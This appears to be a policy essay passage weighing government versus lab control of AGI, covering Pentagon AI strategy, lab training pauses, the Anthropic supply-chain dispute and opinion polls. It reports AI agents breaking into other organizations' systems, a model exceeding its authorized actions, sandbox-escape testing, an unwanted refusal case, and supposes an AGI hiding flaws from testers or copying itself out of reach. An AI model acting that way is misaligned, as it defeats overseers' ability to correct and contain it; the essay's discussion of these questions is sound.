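A lab's founder may be impossible to dismiss, too. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders hold a class of shares with ten votes each, while the ordinary shares sold to the public carry one vote or none. If a founder owns 14 of a company's 100 shares, and his carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, he has 140 of the 226 votes, or 62 percent. That is close to Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but he has enough votes to defeat each proposal.

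Founders can impose loyalty tests too. In 2022 SpaceX, which now owns xAI, fired several employees who had circulated a letter calling Elon Musk's public behavior an embarrassment. The company said the letter had pressured colleagues and distracted them from work. The instruction that once made Grok ignore sources critical of Musk had much the same effect as a politicized intelligence report, because it removed unwelcome evidence before the reader saw it.

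Employees who object can leave, but their leaving does not remove the founder. American voters can replace a president after four years, and the Constitution limits presidents to two terms. Mark Zuckerberg is 42 and has run Meta since 2004. If he stays for 48 years, as J. Edgar Hoover did at the FBI and its predecessor, he will run the company until 2052.

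## Whether the aim of winning would put speed before alignment

Armed forces and intelligence agencies exist to keep the country ahead of its enemies, and critics of government control fear that this purpose would make them rush AGI. They argue that even officials who aren't reckless would tend to treat delay as the main danger. If a rival fields a weapon first, everyone can see that the officials were late, but if they hold a system back to fix a flaw and nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the delay was necessary.

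Armed forces also have good reason to accept imperfect equipment. In a war, a truck that sometimes breaks down is better than no truck, and mechanics can repair it later. That reasoning works when failures are small and fixable. A badly aligned AGI might hide its flaws from testers or copy itself out of reach, and then nobody could fix it.

### The January 2026 memo

The clearest evidence that the aim of winning would put speed before alignment is the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent to Pentagon leaders on January 9. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

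Hegseth did not define "alignment". Elsewhere in the memo, he used "aligned" to describe plans that fit the administration's policy, so he may have meant poor coordination rather than AI that fails to follow instructions. But he also treated caution mainly as an obstacle in the rest of the memo. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must remove, and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. One of his seven priority projects would develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

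In a speech about the strategy, Hegseth said the department now treated barriers such as testing requirements as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the strategy measures success by how fast the department adopts AI rather than by reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of AI's effect on missions. But he did not ask for measures of how often a model acts against its instructions.

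The memo shows what the department's leaders reward, but it is only indirect evidence of how the department would train its own models, because it is about using models that companies have already trained.

Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, gave a similar reason for haste when he took over the Super Intelligence Force in October. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that he also said being first would make it easier to address AI's risks. A few days earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he had rejected a pause and said the government would promote AI and safety together, as it had with aviation.

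Aviation is an awkward example for Clayton. The Federal Aviation Administration long had a legal duty to promote air travel as well as to regulate its safety. Congress removed the duty to promote in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. Congress had similarly broken up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 so that the officials who licensed nuclear power plants would no longer work for an agency that promoted nuclear power.

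Clayton's task force has both jobs. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that later in October he said the country must "lead and lead responsibly" and described plans for a study of AI's risks that would draw on Nobel laureates. David Sacks, who had helped persuade Trump to drop the 90-day review in May, leads the council running the study.

### Signs of caution

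The president's June 5 directive to the agencies is more balanced than Hegseth's memo. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders them to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay", but also requires the systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior to pursue chosen objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. It tells agencies to prioritize research on these qualities and to plan a test range. They had until October 3 to submit standard testing methods for review.

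Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the June directives as a shift away from the administration's earlier hands-off policy. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the directive requires both speed and safeguards. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds much continuity with Biden's policy but asks whether anyone trusts this White House to carry it out. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the directive's promises as lip service, though its complaint is about civil liberties rather than alignment.

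The directive doesn't specify what officials should do when they need a model before its tests are finished, which is when speed and safety conflict. Hegseth's memo favors speed in that case. The directive also requires that no company be able to disable a model the military depends on unless the government approves. Commanders have good reason to want this in a war, but a lab that discovered its model was misbehaving would need the government's permission to switch it off.

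More specific Pentagon rules favor caution in some cases and speed in others. Since September 8, Pentagon programmers have had to treat AI-written code as unverified and test it about as rigorously as code written by people. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must also approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. On September 28, Hegseth signed a memo on defenses against drones that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo also stops the services from repeating a safety review unless a significant change has created a new risk. Limiting repeat reviews is reasonable for a drone jammer, which does much the same thing every time, but would be a poor rule for an AI model whose behavior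 can change when people give it new tools or tasks.

### The bomb and its safety devices

American scientists began the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that December and is the only scientist known to have quit because the German threat had gone. The others carried on, and Robert Oppenheimer later testified that they had never worked harder to speed up the bomb than after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

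The war with Japan gave the Manhattan Project's leaders a real reason to continue. But the race with Germany that had justified the project was over, and they did not use their safe lead to slow down. The leaders of a national AGI project could likewise find new reasons to hurry.

The armed forces later resisted some efforts to make nuclear weapons safer. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear parts, developed better protection against accidents, and in 1974 its engineers urged the government to refit or retire older weapons.

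Officers wanted weapons that would always work when ordered, while Sandia's engineers worried more that weapons might go off without an order. The refits would also have taken money from new weapons. The Air Force kept one type of missile that worried Sandia on bombers ready for takeoff until 1990, 16 years after the warning. No American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, so the older protections were good enough, perhaps with some luck. But the engineers who understood the danger could only recommend a fix to people who had other priorities.

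### Rickover's reactors

The US Navy did much better with the nuclear reactors that power its submarines. Hyman Rickover, an engineer and naval officer, ran the reactor program from 1949 to 1982. The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

In September 1954, a steam pipe burst on the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, while it was docked. Investigators found that the shipyard had installed the wrong kind of pipe and could not tell from its records where else it had done so. Rickover had all the suspect piping torn out and replaced, although this delayed the sea trials. The United States kept its lead despite the delay, as the *Nautilus* went to sea on nuclear power in January 1955, more than three years before the first Soviet nuclear submarine.

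Other military programs in the same rivalry did worse. In January 1961, an Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. That July, a cooling failure on the Soviet submarine K-19 exposed the crew to radiation, and eight men died within weeks. Military rivalry alone therefore doesn't explain how safe a program is.

Rickover had the authority to stop work. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so few officials could overrule him, and his representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported directly to him. He understood the engineering well enough to argue with his contractors, and he personally interviewed the officers who would run the reactors. Because he served for so long, he would still be in charge if a shortcut later caused an accident. An official who expects to leave in two years can take credit for meeting a deadline and let a successor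 deal with the consequences.

Rickover both promoted nuclear power at sea and policed its safety, two jobs that Congress separated for civilian reactors and aviation. Combining them probably worked because he would have taken the blame for an accident, and because sailors lived beside the reactors. But the arrangement depended heavily on one man, whom the Navy found almost impossible to remove and who later admitted accepting gifts from a submarine builder.

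When Rickover retired, President Reagan gave the program's director an eight-year term, which Congress later wrote into law. An AGI project could copy that rule, but most current arrangements differ greatly. Clayton is a lawyer with no background in the tech industry, as AFP notes, and the average intelligence director has lasted about two and a half years. Unlike Rickover, who had the power to insist on safety requirements, the Pentagon's new board has the power to waive them.

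Reactors were also easier to test than AI models are. Rickover's engineers built a full-size submarine reactor on land in Idaho and ran it before the *Nautilus* went to sea. They also understood the physics well. AI researchers have no equally reliable test of what a model will do once it is more capable than its testers. Someone with Rickover's powers could stop an AGI project, but might not know when it was safe to restart it.

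### The labs' pledges and pauses

The labs compete for customers and investors, and their leaders also describe a race with China. Buntz quotes Altman's 2024 argument that a democratic vision for AI must prevail over an authoritarian one, and Amodei's 2025 argument that democracies need better models than China's.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made their caution depend partly on their rivals. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under its new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

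Yet both slowed down later in 2026, mostly after their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems.

| Company and month | What it stopped or delayed | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of this kind | Over. The large run began on August 28 |
| Anthropic, August | Its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Over |
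| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Over since October 1 |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No known release |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model, and the general release of new frontier models | In force. Training could start in January |

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for useful behavior. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller ones to check its safeguards. Other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite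 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets its safety rules.

OpenAI paused training in September after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training less than two weeks after the incident but didn't announce this until October 23.

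OpenAI also halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. The halt is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses, because rivals were releasing new models at the time.

Anthropic's latest training delay will last at least six weeks, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei announced the delay on November 30 and said it was not a response to any specific incident. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and build computing systems that better protect its model weights. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei acknowledged "costly delays",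 according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop the next one, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to investors' demands for new models. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days before the announcement, and its shares had since fallen below their initial price. The company could afford a delay, but it now had many more shareholders who might object to a longer one.

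Lab leaders have therefore made real sacrifices to slow down. But all these delays were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Amodei also rejects stopping altogether, for much the same reason as Clayton. He wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails.

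The agencies have not had to make a comparable choice, because none is known to have trained a frontier model. The labs' record includes actual delays, whereas the evidence on the agencies is mostly orders and speeches. A classified project might also have paused in secret.

### Spending a lead on safety

Supporters of a single national project argue that it could spend more time on safety than any lab could. Suppose the leading American lab could build AGI in 24 months, its closest American rival in 25 and the best Chinese lab in 36. The leading lab could spend only one month on extra safety work before its American rival caught up. If the government merged the two American labs, the project could spend up to 12 months on that work and still finish no later than the Chinese lab.

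The usual reply is that China would speed up. With these invented figures, if news of the project led China to add money and staff and cut its time from 36 months to 27, the project would have three months to spare for safety instead of 12. That is still more than the one month the leading lab would have when competing with other labs, and China would have to finish in under 25 months to leave the project with less. China might manage that by stealing the American model, but if a shortage of chips already limits its progress, more money and urgency might make little difference.

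China might also try to stop the project. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two co-authors warned that an American push for superintelligence could provoke a preemptive strike. They expected countries to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any such project. Experts at RAND thought this too optimistic, because cloud computing can spread the work over many sites and governments would struggle to tell how far a rival had got. A project at one secure site would be an easier target.

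The bigger weakness in the argument for a national project, as Forethought points out, is that politicians who had justified it as a race would find it hard to pause. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* announced Hegseth's strategy, whose stated aim was to extend the American lead. Clayton's claim that being first will help the country address AI's risks holds only if those risks can be addressed after the country has won. If the most dangerous moment comes while the first AGI is still in training, its developers have to do the safety work before they win.

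A law that made every American lab wait until its safeguards were ready could create the same 12 months without a merger. Amodei has asked for something similar, a government power to block models that reach certain capabilities before safety catches up. China would have less reason to see such a law as a weapons program, but the size of the American lead would still limit how long the labs could wait.

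An agreement with China could remove that limit. In September the two governments agreed to open a channel for discussing AI incidents, but on September 29 Trump said he did not want to work with President Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Unless the two countries can check each other's progress, each will have to guess how far ahead it is, and a government that may have only a few weeks' lead will be reluctant to spend months on safety.

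## Who has the right to decide, elected officials or company executives

A government that rushed to develop AGI because it feared China might be making a mistake, but many people would still think it had the right to decide because it has democratic legitimacy. Voters elect the president and Congress, who fund the national security agencies and can appoint and remove their heads. Lab leaders answer to boards and investors, whom the public did not choose.

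Having the right to make a decision is different from making it wisely. A jury that convicts an innocent man was still the right body to try him, and a law professor who spots the mistake has no right to release him from prison. The jury's authority also has limits, since it cannot convict him of a crime he wasn't charged with. Similarly, the world's best alignment researcher has no right to impose her judgment on a country, and a president who has the right to decide must still obey the law.

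### How far a vote reaches

Trump won 49.8 percent of the vote in 2024, and about 64 percent of eligible people voted, so roughly a third of eligible people chose him. That does not make him less legitimate, because every candidate faced the same rules. The election gave him authority over AGI but did not show what voters wanted him to do about it, because it was hardly an issue in the campaign. Voters could respond when they chose a new Congress in November 2026, but they cannot replace the president until 2028.

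Agency heads usually have a stronger link to elected officials than company executives do. The Senate confirmed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, and a narrow confirmation is as valid as any other. An acting official such as Bill Pulte has a weaker claim to decide because the Senate never voted on him for that post.

Officials' promises to use AI only in lawful ways offer little protection where Congress has not set limits. Congress has not banned fully autonomous weapons, for example. The main restraint on them is a Pentagon directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a defense secretary can rewrite. Agencies have also bought Americans' phone-location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Where Congress has not decided, "lawful" largely means whatever the executive branch's lawyers conclude,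 and they kept their reading of Section 215 of the Patriot Act secret for seven years.

A company's authority also comes from the law, which lets owners decide what to sell, on what terms and to whom. That authority covers the company's own products and conduct. It does not entitle a lab's leaders to make rules for people who never agreed to deal with them, although they might end up doing so if their lab had AGI.

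### Glennon's double government

Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University and former counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, doubts that elected officials control national security. In *National Security and Double Government* (2014), he asked why policy changed so little when Barack Obama, who had campaigned against much of it, replaced George W. Bush. Drone strikes increased, the NSA kept collecting phone records, and the prison at Guantánamo Bay stayed open.

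Glennon took his answer from Walter Bagehot, who wrote in 1867 that Britain had two sets of institutions. The monarchy and the House of Lords impressed the public, while the cabinet and the House of Commons governed. Glennon argues that in American security policy, Congress, the courts and even the presidency increasingly serve to impress the public, as the monarchy did. In his account, several hundred senior managers in the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies make most of the real decisions. He calls them "Trumanites", after President Truman, who signed the 1947 law that created much of the system.

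These managers gain power from secrecy, because elected officials cannot consult outsiders about a program whose existence may be secret. They also gain it from expertise, because a senator with a few cleared aides can seldom challenge thousands of specialists. A politician who overrules a warning will take the blame if it comes true, so deferring is safer. The managers can also narrow a president's choices. According to Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), Obama complained in 2009 that the options his commanders had given him for Afghanistan amounted to only one. He then sent 30,000 more troops, close to what they wanted. Glennon thinks the managers mostly believe they are protecting the country, and he does not allege a conspiracy.

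Jack Goldsmith, a Justice Department official under Bush, explained the continuity differently in *Power and Constraint* (2012). By 2009 the courts, Congress and the press had already forced Bush to change many of his programs or put them on a firmer legal footing, so Obama inherited policies that had survived considerable scrutiny. The dismissals of 2025 also count against Glennon's account, since they show that a determined president can break the managers' hold. But the president did this by removing experienced people, some of whom might have told him when he was wrong.

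Both of Glennon's conditions would be more extreme in a classified AGI project. Few legislators would know its details, and fewer could judge whether a training run was safe. The experts advising them would probably come from the labs, so power might return to some of the people the government meant to supervise. Company directors have the same problem, as OpenAI's board found with Altman.

### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

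The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department tests how much elected officials may demand of a lab. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists the undisputed facts. The military and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision. By January 2026 its terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking.

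The department argued that a supplier should have no veto over operations that the law allows. Officials answer to the public for the outcome of a war, and a commander under attack cannot stop to negotiate. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also argued that officials cannot see everything a company has trained a model to do, so they have to be able to trust the company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that backs the administration, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but objected to a supplier taking the work while keeping control over lawful military uses. The department also denied any interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that act without human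 involvement, according to WFMD.

Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the department. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He said Anthropic's limits on these uses came from its knowledge of how its models fail, and he repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. On this account, Anthropic was claiming a right to refuse certain work, not to direct the military.

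The department's best point is the real-time exception, because an executive who grants or refuses permission during an attack would be taking part in a military decision. Anthropic's best point is its offer to leave, which, if accepted, would have let officials keep their authority over the armed forces and the company keep control over what it sells.

On February 24, Hegseth instead gave Amodei three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Making both threats together made the security concern look more like a bargaining tool, although an army can depend on something it does not trust.

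On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the risk designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Both men posted their orders on social media. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". On March 3 he signed formal designations under two laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

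### Why two laws gave two results

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, because each law has its own route for appeals.

| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 supply-chain law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
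| Who ruled, and when | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, by two votes to one |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes |
| Did officials punish the company's speech? | Yes | No, they acted because it refused a contract term |
| Did skipping required procedures matter? | Yes | No |

Lin reasoned that the procurement law was aimed at hidden sabotage, not at a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with the company. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier, but wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

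Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Katsas counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" it, whatever the motive. According to RedState, he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", while Henderson read "manipulate" in context to mean subversive or deceptive interference, not restrictions that a company announces openly.

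Katsas's argument is more convincing about what Anthropic builds into Claude than about what it writes in a contract, because a trained refusal can stop a task without anyone at the company being involved. A contract term cannot stop an operation, and Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude to do. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the evidence of such refusals included a case in which Claude would not answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin described what appears to be the same case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The department tests each new model before using it, which should catch many refusals but perhaps not one that appears only in an unusual emergency.

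The difference between the laws explains why one designation failed and the other survived, but not why the judges disagreed about Hegseth's motive. The two cases involved the same basic facts and record, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Lin pointed out that the department had operated under the two limits for about two years, and that no one had mentioned a supply-chain risk until after the dispute reached the press. She also had more to review, including Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban covering contractors, which are the strongest evidence of punishment. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term is a reason to stop using Claude on military systems, but a poor reason to forbid a contractor to use it for unrelated civilian work.

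The rulings let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the other designation and the wider orders. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company complained in its petition that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The worry is fair because many suppliers build limits into their products, but a secretary must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security.

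The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

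Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The risks he weighed were that an overly restricted model would fail in an operation and that an unrestricted one would pick the wrong targets. His opinion supports the government's right to choose what the military uses, but it does not give the military a right to own or run the company that makes it.

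### The suspension of Fable 5

In the Fable 5 affair of June 2026, the government went further and interfered with what Anthropic could offer everyone else. Anthropic carried out the suspension itself, in response to a government instruction to restrict access.

The legal basis for that instruction remains unclear. The June 2 executive order did not supply one, since review under it is voluntary. The two supply-chain laws concern what the government and its contractors buy, so they would not have let officials withdraw a product from the public. Export-control law might provide some authority, because it lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, and sometimes to foreigners inside the United States. But it would not obviously cover an American using the model at home.

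Stopping a dangerous product is a normal job for a government, and the officials may have been right about the danger. But they need a law that says who can order a suspension, on what evidence and for how long. Without such a law, a court has no clear standard for judging the order, and voters cannot tell which official to blame for a mistake. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may also obey an instruction it could have successfully challenged.

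### What legitimacy assigns to the government

Elected officials have the better claim to decide when the country uses force, whom it may watch and what dangers private companies may impose on the public. They can therefore stop a lab from training or releasing a model that threatens other people, even if the lab's leaders consider it safe. But the decision should rest on a law passed by Congress and remain open to challenge in court. The executive branch alone does not represent the voters, who also elect Congress, sometimes to oppose the president.

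A lab should normally be free to refuse government work and to say why in public. In an emergency, Congress can authorize the government to compel a lab to do the work, with compensation and judicial review, as it has done for some industrial goods. An official who dislikes a company's opinions has no comparable right to cut it off from its other customers.

The government can have the right to set the rules for AGI without building or holding it. The US government controls the country's nuclear weapons but licenses private companies to run most of its nuclear power plants. Which arrangement suits AGI depends on how much power it gives its holder. Today's models give companies influence, but customers can still use a rival's. For now, public rules and inspections can address the objection that lab leaders are unelected.

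That answer would no longer be enough if one system could defeat an army or take over much of the economy. Whoever controlled it could rule other people without their consent, and owning the company that built it would not give anyone that right. Congress would then have to decide whether to forbid the system, leave it with a licensed company under strict controls, or place it under public control. Public control need not mean control by the security agencies, whose secrecy would make it harder for voters to judge what they did with AGI.

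## Whom the public trusts to manage advanced AI

Even if a government has the right to control AGI, most people may not want it to. Opinion polls are the best evidence of what people would accept, though few pollsters have asked about AGI itself. The answers also depend heavily on the question. For example, Americans tend to side with an AI company when the government wants to use a model in ways the company forbids, but with the government when the two disagree about whether a model is safe.

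### The 2018 survey

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports one of the oldest and most detailed surveys on this subject. In June 2018, the polling firm YouGov asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various organizations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". Each person rated five organizations chosen at random, so roughly 600 to 730 people rated each one. The table shows how many had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence in the American organizations, based on figures from the Center for the Governance of AI, the Oxford group that ran the survey.

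| Organization | Confident in it to develop AI |
|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% |
| The US military | 49% |
| Tech companies in general | 44% |
| Microsoft | 44% |
| Amazon | 40% |
| A nonprofit such as OpenAI | 40% |
| Google | 39% |
| NSA | 38% |
| Apple | 37% |
| FBI | 35% |
| CIA | 35% |
| The US civilian government | 30% |
| Facebook | 19% |

The military's five-point lead over tech companies could be due to chance in samples of this size, but its lead of more than 11 points over the NSA is too large for that. People evidently distinguish between the military and intelligence agencies, so a poll showing trust in "the military" is weak evidence that they would accept an AGI project run by the NSA or the CIA.

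Respondents also distinguish between companies. Facebook's rating came soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook users' data, but people had already rated Facebook poorly in a 2017 pilot survey. The survey listed OpenAI as an example of a nonprofit, so its 40 percent figure doesn't apply to the company it has since become.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked whom people trusted to "manage the development and use of AI". About 42 percent were confident in tech companies and 27 percent in the federal government. The question omitted the military and the intelligence agencies, so the survey can't show whether people who would let the military build AI would also let it govern AI built by others. Respondents had modest AI in mind, too, since the questionnaire's examples included blocking spam and recommending films.

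### When government and companies are both on the list

More recent surveys find little trust in either potential steward. Anthropic (2026) had YouGov question 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. Twenty percent trusted the federal government and 43 percent trusted independent experts. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but it had no reason to exaggerate public distrust of AI companies.

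The ranking changes when pollsters list parts of the government separately. In late 2025, Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, and 28 percent chose the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The tech industry came first, but 61 percent chose some part of government. *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports a later Fox News poll in which voters considered big tech a greater threat to the country than big government.

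The question closest to stewardship comes from RAND's *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), which asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a public-private or a multinational partnership. The US government and private firms each had moderate support.

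In one survey, people who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. A president who wanted a national project might therefore gain support by stressing the Chinese threat, although this correlation doesn't prove that it would work.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, asked specifically about expert-level and superhuman AI. For both, people thought international scientific organizations should have the most say over development, followed by national regulators, with tech companies fourth. *AI Governance*, a survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes new ways of governing AI, also found more trust in independent experts and nonprofits than in companies, federal agencies or elected officials.

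Part of the experts' appeal may come from the wording, since "independent" sounds favorable and the experts are unspecified. An expert panel could inspect a lab or veto a release, but someone else would still have to train the model and guard its weights. These results therefore suggest more support for outside checks on whoever holds AGI than for either national security agencies or lab leaders.

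### Who would be limiting whom

In 2026 three pollsters asked people to choose between the government and AI companies in a dispute:

- The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, had Morning Consult survey 1,976 adults on February 25, the day after Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. The results appeared in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).
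- Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) covers 1,541 registered voters, questioned from March 8 to 12, after Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) covers 1,690 adults, questioned on June 18 and 19, the month of the Fable 5 affair.

| Pollster and question | Government side | Company side |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF: must AI companies give the military full access, or may they restrict uses such as domestic surveillance? | 29% | 53% |
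| Change Research: do you side with Hegseth or Anthropic? | 31% | 47% |
| Verasight: who should have the final say when government and AI companies disagree about safety? | 49% | 15% |
| Verasight: whom do you trust more to judge whether a model is safe, the government or Anthropic? | 30% | 14% |

The company side won both questions about military use and lost both questions about safety. One explanation is that people backed whoever was trying to limit AI. Anthropic was refusing certain military uses of its model, while a government with the final say on safety could stop a risky release. This explanation also fits Verasight's survey, in which 81 percent supported letting the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk, and ITIF's, in which 79 percent wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The polls used different samples in different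 months, so this explanation is only plausible. If it is right, neither side can treat its wins as support for giving it control of AGI.

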